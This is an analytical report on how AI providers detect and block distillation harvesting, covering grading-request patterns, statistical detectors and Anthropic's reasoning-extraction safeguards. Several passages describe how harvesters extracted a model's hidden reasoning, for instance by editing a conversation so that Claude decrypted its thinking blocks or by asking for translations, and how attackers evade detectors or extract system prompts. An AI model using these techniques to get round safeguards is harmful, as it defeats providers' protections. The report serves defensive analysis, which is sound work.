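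### Students, auditors and developers

A student who asks for every step wants to understand one problem, and often follows up by asking why the model squared both sides or saying that the third line makes no sense. Harvesting pipelines seldom need such follow-ups, since no one is reading the reply to learn algebra. A tutoring company is harder to tell apart from a harvester, because its app may add "show every step" to thousands of questions and require a fixed format so that pupils can reveal one hint at a time. That instruction would look a lot like Alibaba's, and the main difference would be the pupils' own questions.

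Auditors have reason to ask a model to explain finished answers. For example, auditors at a bank that uses a language model to help assess loan applications might review 20,000 past refusals by sending the model each file and decision and asking for the reasons behind it. These prompts have the same parts as DeepSeek's, but their subject is much narrower, and the answers are decisions about the bank's own customers rather than solutions to exam questions.

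Auditors also have a stricter standard than harvesters, because they need the model's actual reason for refusing. If the model invents a sensible reason that played no part in the refusal, a harvester can still use the text for training, but the audit fails. Auditors should therefore prefer reasoning recorded at the time of the decision to an explanation written afterwards. Hidden reasoning makes this harder, and a summary helps only if it keeps the reason behind the refusal.

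Developers who run agents have a similar complaint. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing over a long task. O'Shei accepts that the chain of thought is not always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong, early enough to stop the agent before it does something destructive. OpenAI's own experiment gives this argument some support, because exact traces taught a student model more than summaries did, so the summaries must leave out something useful. It is less certain that a developer would miss the same things as a student model.

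Many developers also ask for reasoning between tags with no intention of training a model. Anthropic's prompting guide used to recommend separate tags for thinking and for the answer because they make the output easier to process. Prompts that follow this advice are still in use, and a classifier trained on Alibaba's campaign could easily flag them unless the provider also checks which accounts send them.

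The new defences affect even developers who never ask for hidden reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that with GPT-6.2, editing an earlier part of a conversation makes the system discard the reasoning that came after it. Developers make these edits for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long tool result to save money. The model then has to redo its reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the conversation without rewriting it, or to use its own tool for compressing long histories.

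OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November, prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning. The prohibition applies even to people who do not train a model themselves. A safety researcher who tries to extract the reasoning without OpenAI's permission therefore breaks the rule, even though no harvesting is involved.

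## Requests for grading, ranking and new tasks

Developers hide a model's reasoning to stop other companies from training on it, but this does little to stop a harvester from using the model as a judge. The student model writes answers, the teacher model scores them, and the scores determine which kinds of answer the student learns to write.

### How scores train a student

The criteria in a rubric may cover correctness, completeness, clarity or safety, among other things, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains. In the simplest scheme, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, a judge model gives an answer a verdict on each of $m$ criteria, 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The reward $s$ is the average of the verdicts $v_1$ to $v_m$, and therefore the share of criteria that the answer passes:

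$$s = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_m}{m}$$

Suppose a harvester wants its student to get better at explaining medical decisions. One request to the teacher might contain a patient's question about why the doctor refused antibiotics for a cold, four answers from the student, five criteria, and an instruction to reply only with ones and zeros in JSON. In this invented example, the teacher's whole reply is 20 digits:

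| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that viruses cause colds and antibiotics work on bacteria | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Names a harm of needless antibiotics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says when to see the doctor again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains every medical term | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Reward* | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

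A common next step is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a training method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each reward $s_i$ with the others in its group to get an advantage $A_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{standard deviation}(s)}$$

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the wording of A and B more likely and that of C and D less likely. All four answers left out when to see the doctor again, so that criterion did not affect the comparison. The student can learn to include this information only after one of its attempts happens to do so.

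The request looks quite unlike a patient's question. It contains four answers to the same question, because GRPO compares answers within a group, and it asks for numeric scores for each answer on the same criteria. The prompt is also unusually long for the output it requests, with perhaps 700 words of input for 20 digits of output. A harvester that wants reasoning instead sends a short problem and collects a long reply.

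Another sign appears only over time, as the student's answers improve. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a student on science questions, and its average rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. A provider could look for such a rise without grading any answers itself, because its model has already returned the scores. A rise of 0.4 would be obvious in the average of 250 answers, which is accurate to about 0.02 if individual scores vary by about 0.3, or somewhat less accurate if many of them answer the same question.

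The rise in scores may disappear if the criteria get stricter. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes training a rubric writer alongside the student, so that the criteria stay informative as the answers get better. A student could then improve for weeks while its scores stayed flat. The provider would have to regrade some old and new answers with a single rubric to see the improvement.

### From one batch to continuous grading

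People were using commercial models as graders well before the disclosures of 2026. UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues published in October 2023, is a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, drawn from a pool of 17 models. In each grading request, GPT-4 read all four answers to a prompt and scored them from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty or helpfulness. The request explained what each score meant. With one request per quality, that makes about 256,000 requests and a million scores.

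Four scored answers can give up to six pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on such pairs, using essentially the same formula as Chi and colleagues' discriminator. Within weeks, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the collection to train its Zephyr chat model.

OpenAI's logs for UltraFeedback would have contained several answers per question, fixed criteria and numeric scores. The answers would not have steadily improved, because they came from models that were already trained, and GPT-4 finished scoring them before anyone trained a student model on the results.

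*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instead used commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, to write the criteria. The models received medical and science questions with reference answers and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question. Each item was labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The rubrics then supplied the rewards for training smaller models with GRPO. A provider would see requests that included a question and a reference answer but no other answers to grade, and each question would have its own criteria.

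*Autorubric* (2026) uses a commercial model as the judge inside a training loop. The researchers used 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each, and kept a fifth of the prompts for validation. A small Qwen model wrote eight answers to each training prompt, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored them. The run had 50 steps of 32 prompts each, for a total of 12,800 answers and about 95,000 decisions on individual criteria. The judging cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer.

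The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini grade new answers from before and during training, to check whether the gains depended on using Gemini as the grader. The result pointed in the same direction but was inconclusive. A harvester worried about relying on one grader would have a similar reason to send its student model's answers to a second provider.

Continuous grading by a commercial model is convenient but not essential. Xie and colleagues brought their student to a final score of 0.643 with a local judge of only 1.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter judge took 10.7 times as long and brought the student to 0.594. A harvester might collect one large batch of grades, train a small judge on them, and do all later grading on its own machines. The provider would see a burst of requests like UltraFeedback's but would not see the student's later progress.

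### DeepSeek's grading and rewriting requests

In the DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, some requests had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not say how many of the campaign's more than 150,000 exchanges involved grading.

Even if all 150,000 exchanges had been grading requests, with one answer graded in each, they would cover only about 12 training runs of the size in *Autorubric*. The recipe of Hong and colleagues needs 32 to 96 verdicts per problem, so the same exchanges would cover between about 1,600 and 4,700 problems. That is enough for experiments with a small model, but probably not for the main training of a large one.

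Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar point. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls the extent of DeepSeek's use "actually quite small". In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he accepts that DeepSeek and others sent Claude requests designed for reinforcement learning, but doubts that this had much effect. He argues that graders are messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use this way. He thinks distillation helps mainly through supervised fine-tuning.

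The numbers support Lambert on DeepSeek. His argument about cost is less convincing as a general rule, because a cheaper model can do the grading, as it did in *Autorubric*. Harvesters also may not pay full price, since Anthropic says the proxy services they use often rely on stolen cards and access keys. Even a grading campaign that barely improves the student model produces the same kinds of prompts as one that works.

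DeepSeek also had Claude produce "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about subjects such as dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the likely aim was to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. A developer could pair each sensitive question with a safe version and use the pairs for supervised fine-tuning.

Such requests are some evidence that the sender is a Chinese company, since few companies outside China have to follow Chinese censorship rules in their products. But a games publisher adapting its dialogue for the Chinese market or a researcher studying censorship could send similar requests. Anthropic traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, so its attribution did not depend on the subject matter.

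OpenAI had accused DeepSeek eleven days earlier, in a letter to the US House Select Committee on China. Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee dates the letter to 12 February. According to The News, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked the source of the requests. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation "in programmatic ways".

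The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) adds that the letter covered other Chinese AI companies and university laboratories. OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but said it does not allow customers to build "imitation frontier AI models" from its outputs.

A harvester that uses the teacher to score answers during training needs code like this, because training cannot continue until each step's scores arrive. But most business customers also send their requests with code, and code can collect ordinary answers as easily as grades. The accusation is therefore stronger evidence of organised collection than of any particular training method.

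### Zhipu's judging, cleaning and filtering

In its September report, Anthropic describes much wider use by Zhipu. Zhipu had Claude judge model outputs, score and filter training data, clean up reasoning it had harvested, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Anthropic thinks Zhipu probably used the results throughout its training pipeline. Xiaomi also used Claude to judge the quality of some answers.

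Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during ten days in June and says that most of them served to clean distilled outputs. In the same period, it counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through Zhipu's program for cleaning extracted reasoning. Most of 3 million would be at least 1.5 million, about twice that count, so the count presumably covers only part of the cleaning. Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts. If these carried all the traffic, each averaged about 1,100 exchanges a day.

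A cleaning request might contain several pages of reasoning and ask for the same steps without repetitions or false starts. People often edit text with chatbots, but here the text came from the provider's own model. If the provider keeps a record of the model's hidden reasoning, it can search that record for the three-word sequences (shingles) in the pasted text. A close match would be strong evidence of extraction, because an ordinary customer who has only seen a summary could not paste in pages of the original.

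Such a search would miss some cases. Anthropic describes one harvester that extracted Claude's reasoning by telling it to translate its earlier reasoning into various languages, and a translation shares few shingles with the original. A provider also can't search records it has agreed not to keep.

Scoring answers to filter them looks different to a provider from scoring them to reward a student model. A filter needs only one answer per question, and the program discards answers that score below a cut-off. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an Alibaba paper from April 2025 in which researchers generated material in languages other than Chinese with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. When a harvester has the teacher model do this scoring, the provider sees grading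 at scale, but doesn't see groups of answers to the same question or a student's answers improving over time.

Zhipu also used Claude to grade another company's model. Its researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges, had the top model of a second US laboratory solve them, and then used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the responses. Neither company's logs alone would have contained the whole pipeline, because the second laboratory received the challenges and Anthropic received mostly grading requests. The answers that Claude graded also would not have improved from week to week, because a finished model wrote them.

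### Why harvesters keep needing new tasks

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing. For a task that a program marks simply right or wrong, with a chance $p$ that each attempt succeeds, the probability of such a wasted group is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

This is less than 1% at $p = 0.5$, about 43% at 0.9 and about 66% at 0.95. Tasks that suited the student at the start therefore become nearly useless as it improves, and the developer has to find harder ones. Rubrics with many criteria produce fewer ties, but the same problem arises when the student passes almost every criterion.

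Lambert says getting prompts is often the hardest part of collecting training data today, especially prompts with carefully designed environments. An environment is the setting in which the student attempts a task. For a programming task, it might be a copy of a codebase with one bug, the tools to edit and run it, and tests that pass only after a correct repair. Writing all this by hand takes a skilled programmer hours, so it is attractive to have a strong model do it.

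Zhipu's requests for tasks, solutions and tests cover most of such a package. Each part is ordinary on its own, because teachers routinely ask for exam questions with solutions and programmers routinely ask for tests. But a programmer usually wants tests for code that already exists and comes back when one fails. A harvester may ask for a broken program that nobody uses, along with its repair and tests, and then ask for another.

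The difficulty of the requested tasks may be more revealing than the request itself. A school wants problems that suit its pupils' age, while a harvester wants problems that its student model solves some of the time. The harvester might therefore paste in failed attempts and ask for something slightly easier, or report that a problem has become too easy. If requests for harder tasks increase while the scores in grading requests from the same accounts rise, a training run would explain both. This is an inference from how the training works, and none of the disclosures reports such a pattern.

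### Evaluation or training?

Companies routinely use models as graders to test their products and compare versions before a release, and AI developers also use them in their own training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes graders at OpenAI that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, notes that rubrics for guiding model judges have spread from evaluation to training rewards. The same grading prompt can therefore be used for evaluation or training.

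The Frontier Model Forum's autograding category is distinguished by requests for an explanation with the score. Such a request does not show whether the sender is harvesting capabilities either, because a company that wants to fix its chatbot also needs to know why an answer failed.

A provider has a better chance of telling the two apart by looking at many grading requests together. The differences below are inferences from how people evaluate and train models, and no study cited here has measured how reliable they are:

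| | Points towards evaluation | Points towards training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The same test set each time | New questions every day |
| Timing | Occasional runs, often before a release | Steady volume for days or weeks |
| Answers per question | One or a few from each version | Many from the same version |
| Average score | Jumps when the product changes | Climbs gradually |

The first difference is a weak sign because small training projects reuse their questions. The *Autorubric* run went through its roughly 320 training questions five times, with eight new answers to each question every time, so the judge scored 40 different answers per question. A company that tests one new version of its chatbot a week would take about nine months to reach 40. Counting different answers per question over a short period may therefore work better than checking whether the questions are new.

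Steady volume can also be innocent. A company may have a judge score a sample of its chatbot's live conversations, which supply new questions around the clock. But the company would usually send one answer per question, and the average score would stay about the same until somebody changed the chatbot.

Some products also send many answers per question. An app can generate eight answers to each customer's question, have a strong model pick the best, and show only that one. On any given day, this looks very much like a training run. The main difference is that the app's answers don't improve over the following weeks. Even gradual improvement is not conclusive, because developers use software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score higher, which can improve answers over hours or days without any model being trained.

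A harvester can also hide the clearest signs by sending one answer and one criterion at a time, from different accounts, so that no request contains a group of answers. The provider then has to gather all the requests that contain the same question, using the same near-duplicate search that finds prompt families. Here the shared text is the question and the criteria, and the answer is the slot.

Even if the evidence points to training, the training may be legitimate. A hospital might train a small model to write clearer discharge letters, with a commercial model as the judge, and its requests would show every feature in the right-hand column. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's terms restrict using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission. Whether the hospital's model competes with the provider's depends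 on what the model is for and what the contract allows, so the provider would have to ask the hospital before treating its grading requests as harvesting.

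## Combining the signs into a decision

The hospital's requests would show several signs of harvesting at once, including a template, a narrow subject and answers graded in groups. Each sign is weak evidence, because many honest customers show it too. The provider still has to decide what to do about the account, so it needs to know how strong the evidence is when the signs are combined and how often acting on it would be a mistake.

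### Adding up weak evidence

A sign's strength is its likelihood ratio, the share of harvesting accounts that show the sign divided by the share of innocent accounts that show it. If 80% of harvesting accounts and 4% of innocent accounts use templates, the ratio is 20. A sign that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way, even if it looks suspicious.

Bayes' rule combines the ratios. It works with odds, here the number of harvesting accounts for each innocent one. For three independent signs with ratios $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$,

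$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3$$

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one harvesting account for every 10,000 innocent ones, and an account shows three signs with ratios of 20, 10 and 5. The odds of harvesting become 1,000 to 10,000, or 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The three signs make harvesting about 900 times more probable, but the account is still probably innocent because harvesting is so rare to begin with.

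The absence of a sign also changes the odds. In the same example, 20% of harvesting accounts and 96% of innocent ones use no template, so the absence of a template has a ratio of about 0.2 and cuts the odds of harvesting to about a fifth. A harvester that sends real people's questions, as Chi and colleagues did, would therefore look more innocent than an account nobody had examined.

It is hard to measure how much more common a sign is among harvesters than among innocent customers. A provider can estimate the rate among innocent customers by sampling ordinary accounts, but it can estimate the rate among harvesters only from those it has caught. If it caught them by searching for templates, nearly all of them will have used templates, and templates will look like a stronger sign than they are.

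The ratios also depend on which accounts the provider compares. Templates are rare among people who type into a chat window and nearly universal among companies whose software calls the model, so a template has a ratio close to 1 for an account that clearly belongs to such a company. The starting odds may be higher in that group, perhaps 1 to 500, because harvesters also use software. The provider has to take the starting odds and the ratios from the same group, or it will count the evidence of automation twice.

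### Signs with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that within each group, an account with one sign is no more likely than others to have the next. Templates, narrow coverage and fixed output formats are not independent, because all three are common in automated work. For example, a retailer that sorts product reviews overnight reuses one instruction for a single task and asks for JSON because a program reads the results.

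Suppose that narrow coverage alone has a ratio of 10 and a fixed format alone has a ratio of 5, as before, but that the signs tend to occur together:

| | Harvesting accounts | Innocent accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a template | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Also have narrow coverage, among those with a template | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Also use a fixed format, among those with both | 89% | 80% | 1.1 |
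| Show all three signs | 64% | 1.6% | 40 |

Once the provider has seen the template, the other two signs add very little. The combined ratio is 40 instead of 1,000, the odds are 1 to 250 instead of 1 to 10, and the probability is 0.4% instead of 9%. These percentages are invented too, but any real overlap among innocent customers would also lower the probability.

A provider can avoid the error by counting how often the signs occur together, or by training a classifier on all of them at once. The classifier would learn to give overlapping signs less weight. Both methods require enough confirmed cases of harvesting to learn from.

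A sign with a different cause may be more useful. Automation explains why one account uses a template, but not why hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts use the same unpublished one. If finding a shared template had a likelihood ratio of 100 even among accounts with the other three signs, it would raise the odds of harvesting from 1:250 to 1:2.5, a probability of about 29%. A prompt that contains pages of the model's hidden reasoning would be even stronger evidence.

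### When harvesters are rare

A provider usually sets a detector to flag accounts above some score, then measures two rates: the share of harvesting accounts it flags and the share of innocent ones it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector flags 90% of harvesting accounts and has a false positive rate of only 0.1%, and the provider has 10 million innocent accounts:

| Harvesting accounts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
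|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |

Both rows use the same detector and differ only in the number of harvesters. The number of innocent accounts is invented for illustration, but both rows are plausible. Anthropic's February disclosure involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, while Zhipu later used only 273.

With 1,000 harvesting accounts, catching every one of them would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would instead raise that share to 47%. When harvesters are rare, a provider therefore gains much more from reducing false alarms than from catching more harvesters.

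Repeated testing flags more innocent customers. If the provider ran this detector every week and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 5% of innocent customers, or 500,000 accounts, at least once a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same customers each week, because their software keeps sending the same prompts. The yearly total would then be lower, but those customers would be flagged repeatedly.

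Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens next. A ban makes sense only when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{harm of banning an innocent customer}}{\text{harm of leaving a harvester active}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the account is harvesting. If a wrongful ban is 20 times as harmful, $p$ has to exceed 95%. A review by a member of staff does the customer much less harm, so 8% may be plenty. It means about 12 reviews for each harvester found.

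A provider can also use one detector to check another's flags. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a jailbreak defence in which a fast classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first can have a higher false positive rate because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal. If the first flagged 5% of innocent requests and the second flagged 2% of those, 0.1% of innocent requests would be refused, and the slower classifier would process about a twentieth of the traffic. The 2% has to be measured on requests that the first classifier flagged, since those are harder to classify.

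### A detector that uses only the text of queries

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (June 2026), by three researchers at Florida State University, tests how much a provider can detect from the embedding of each query alone, without account details, timing or the model's responses. The detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare each window of 1,500 queries with 20 sets of 1,500 past innocent queries. The window's score is the average of the 20 discrepancies, and the detector raises an alarm if this is higher than 95% of the scores that innocent sets get when compared with one another.

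The measured false alarm rate was 0.3%, lower than the 5% one might expect from that threshold. This is probably because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

The researchers tested 14 pairings of harvesting queries with ordinary ones. The harvesting queries came from four published methods and included questions that explore medical knowledge, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The ordinary queries included film reviews, news articles and medical questions from real chats. Harvesting queries made up 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or all of a window.

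For comparison, the researchers adapted six older methods, giving each the same embeddings, innocent data and windows. PRADA, from 2019, was designed to catch people copying image classifiers, and checks whether the distances between queries follow a bell curve. SEAT, from 2021, looks for accounts that send many pairs of similar images. A third method uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query is from the centre of the innocent ones, allowing for how spread out they are. The last column below divides the detection rate at 5% by the false alarm rate, which gives the likelihood ratio of an alarm:

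| Method | False alarms | Detected at 5% | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% | Ratio at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | about 200 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% | 5.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% | 2.3 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% | 2.6 |

Mahalanobis distance caught the most windows with 5% harvesting, but an alarm from it multiplies the odds of harvesting by only five. An alarm from MMD is far stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by roughly 200. That figure is imprecise because MMD's false alarm rate of 0.3% is based on only about six false alarms, from 50 innocent windows for each pairing in each of three runs.

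The older methods did even worse in their original form. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of innocent users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance. SEAT's figures were 14.3% and 15.0%. Part of the improvement came from raising an alarm for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. This raised SEAT's average detection rate from 33.9% to 78.2% but nearly doubled its false alarms. Harvesting queries can evidently be more or less alike than ordinary ones.

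The detector's first weakness is that it can miss small amounts of harvesting. In a test on five of the pairings, it caught 74.4% of windows with 5% harvesting when they held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when they held 100. A harvester whose accounts each send 100 queries would therefore be hard to catch unless the provider pooled the accounts. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection from 74.4% to 83.6%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from zero to 1.6%.

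Undetected harvesting in the past data does more damage. When 1% of the supposedly innocent queries came from harvesters, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 10% did, the detector learned to treat that mixture as normal, so it raised alarms on 93.9% of clean windows and on none of those with 10% harvesting. The researchers recommend starting from trusted data and controlling what is added later.

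**A harvester that adapts** can partly avoid detection, but in the researchers' test this made its student less accurate. They copied a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using queries chosen to resemble ordinary traffic. Detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70%, while the student's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the student lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The disguise made no difference where harvesting made up 10% or more of the window. The researchers did not test stronger attacks, such as paraphrasing a large pool of queries.

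The false alarm rate would probably be higher on a real service. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* found that MMD raised alarms in 11.6% of innocent weeks. One likely reason for the difference is that the Florida State researchers split each collection of ordinary queries into past and present data, so ordinary use never changed between the two.

A service with 100 million requests a day would fill about 67,000 windows, so even a 0.3% false alarm rate would produce about 200 false alarms daily. Staff would still have to find out which queries caused each one.

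### Links between queries

MMD ignores the order of the queries in a window. Research on a related kind of theft suggests that the links between queries are also useful. Rivals or attackers sometimes try to get an application's model to reveal its hidden system prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for this called AdvGuard. A question about an assistant's guidelines is harmless on its own, and so is a request for more precise wording, but a series of such questions may be an attempt to recover the system prompt word for word.

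AdvGuard checks each query before the model answers:

1. A classifier scores the query by itself and blocks obvious attempts.
2. If the query passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier query, provided the two embeddings are close enough. Over time, the links form a graph.
3. AdvGuard picks out groups of linked queries with unusually high total similarity.
4. A neural network designed for graphs examines how the links in each group connect and how strong they are, and decides whether the group is an attack.

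In tests with four families of attacks and five kinds of innocent use, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 3.4%. The share it caught was up to 36% higher than the strongest competing detector's. It also caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families that the researchers had left out of its training, which suggests that it had learned more than the wording of particular attacks. When two automated attackers adapted to its decisions, they recovered an exact copy of the system prompt in at most 1% of cases. These results cover the whole system, including the classifier for single queries, so they do not show how much the links contributed.

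The idea applies best to attempts to extract hidden reasoning, because the sender has one aim and keeps changing the wording. The harvester that tried more than 12,000 techniques on Claude did this. AdvGuard would be much less useful against someone collecting answers to thousands of different problems, since those queries need not be closely related.

Campaigns spread across accounts are a bigger obstacle. AdvGuard builds a separate graph for each session, and Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who work together across accounts. A provider could build one graph for all its traffic, using locality-sensitive hashing to find similar queries quickly, but that graph would also link unrelated customers who asked about the same thing. AdvGuard was trained to recognise innocent follow-up questions within a conversation, which is a different task from recognising innocent similarity between the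 queries of millions of customers.

Its false positive rate of 3.4% would also be too high for decisions about accounts, because checking 10 million innocent accounts once each would flag 340,000 of them. That rate may be tolerable when a mistake blocks one question to a customer-service bot.

### Anthropic's results of October 2026

Anthropic's announcement of 12 October is the main public evidence of how such defences perform on real traffic. Anthropic said the new methods had reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", which is also a reduction of 90 to 99%.

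The figure therefore seems to measure extracted reasoning. It would not show whether harvesters were collecting fewer ordinary answers, grades or new tasks. It would also leave out extraction by any new technique that escaped Anthropic's detectors, until somebody noticed it. But unlike OpenAI's extraction tests, which used simulated attackers, the figure describes what real harvesters got.

In *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) adds that the system's false positive rate is below 0.1%. Anthropic said the system was roughly as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. The company also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

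杨 gives no unit for the 0.1% rate, but it is most likely a share of requests. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, describes a classifier that declines a single request without closing the account and returns the reason, which may be "reasoning_extraction".

The share of detections that are correct depends heavily on whether the detector checks accounts or individual requests. Suppose again that 1,000 of about 10 million accounts are harvesting, and that a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate checks every request. If each innocent account sends 10 requests a day, the detector refuses 100,000 innocent requests daily. If each harvesting account sends 860 a day, as Alibaba's did at the campaign's peak, it also refuses 774,000 harvesting requests, so 89% of refusals are correct. If each harvesting account sends only two a day, as in the July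 campaign against OpenAI, about 2% are correct. When the same rates were applied to accounts, the share was 8%.

A low rate of mistaken refusals per request can also add up over a long task. An agent that sends 200 innocent requests, each with a 0.1% chance of refusal, has an 18% chance of being refused at least once. In practice, mistaken refusals are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A developer whose software includes an instruction that triggers refusals in every prompt may have every request refused, while most developers may never see a refusal.

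**What the classifiers contributed.** Anthropic's reduction of 90 to 99% is the combined result of several measures, some of which do not judge the wording of prompts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes the most important of these. Like OpenAI, Anthropic encrypts the model's reasoning before giving it to developers, who receive it in "thinking blocks" and send these back with the next request. Harvesters found that by editing the conversation before a block, they could get Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents.

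The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. If any of these have changed, it returns an error or, if the developer prefers, removes the block. A harvester cannot bypass this check by rewording the request.

In October, the check applied only to accounts created since 31 August, where Anthropic saw the highest concentration of abuse. Any reduction on older accounts must have come from other measures, such as classifiers and bans. The check may have caused much of the reduction on new accounts. Anthropic extended it to all accounts in November, but only for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

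Some models' thinking blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, which makes it harder for a banned harvester to move stored encrypted reasoning to new accounts. The developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, adds that the API can ignore blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing. In its November report, OpenAI likewise separates protecting individual requests from investigating coordinated campaigns.

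### What wrongly blocked developers face

When the classifier declines a request, the developer gets a response that names the category. The documentation lists prompts that commonly cause refusals for reasoning extraction: those that ask for a scratchpad before the answer, a "reasoning" field in JSON output, or a running log of the model's thoughts. The instruction may be in a system prompt or tool description, where a developer might not think to look. Prompts that follow Anthropic's earlier advice about thinking tags clearly risk being refused.

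Developers can still ask the model for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of what it did, and they can request Anthropic's summary of its reasoning. That should be enough for most tutoring apps, but may not be for someone studying exactly where an agent went wrong.

For some other kinds of refusal, the API can automatically pass the request to a different model. Anthropic recommends no alternative model for reasoning extraction refusals, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt. If the new version also fails, the only remaining option is to contact support with the request number. This guidance is clearer than the notice Powell's company received from Microsoft.

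Developers also pay for some requests that are refused by mistake. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had stopped charging for requests that it refused before Claude wrote anything. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, it resumed charging on 24 September for three categories: biology, reasoning extraction and help with developing competing models. It chose these because it measured "low volumes of false positives" in them, and says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can be flagged as help with developing competing models.

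The charge for a refused request is small for both harvesters and honest customers. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so a refused request of 100,000 tokens costs 40 cents. If a harvester repeated the trial of 12,000 techniques with prompts of 1,000 tokens and every one was refused, it would pay only $48. That amount would hardly matter to it, especially if it used stolen cards. An honest company could run up a larger bill if faulty software kept resending a long conversation.

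The check on thinking blocks affects a different group of developers, whose problems the 0.1% probably does not include. It returns an error for any edit, whatever its purpose, so honest developers get errors by design, not because a classifier misjudged them. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and offers replacements for them, some still in beta. Developers can also have the affected blocks removed, but Claude then works without its earlier reasoning, as GPT-6.2 does after an edit.

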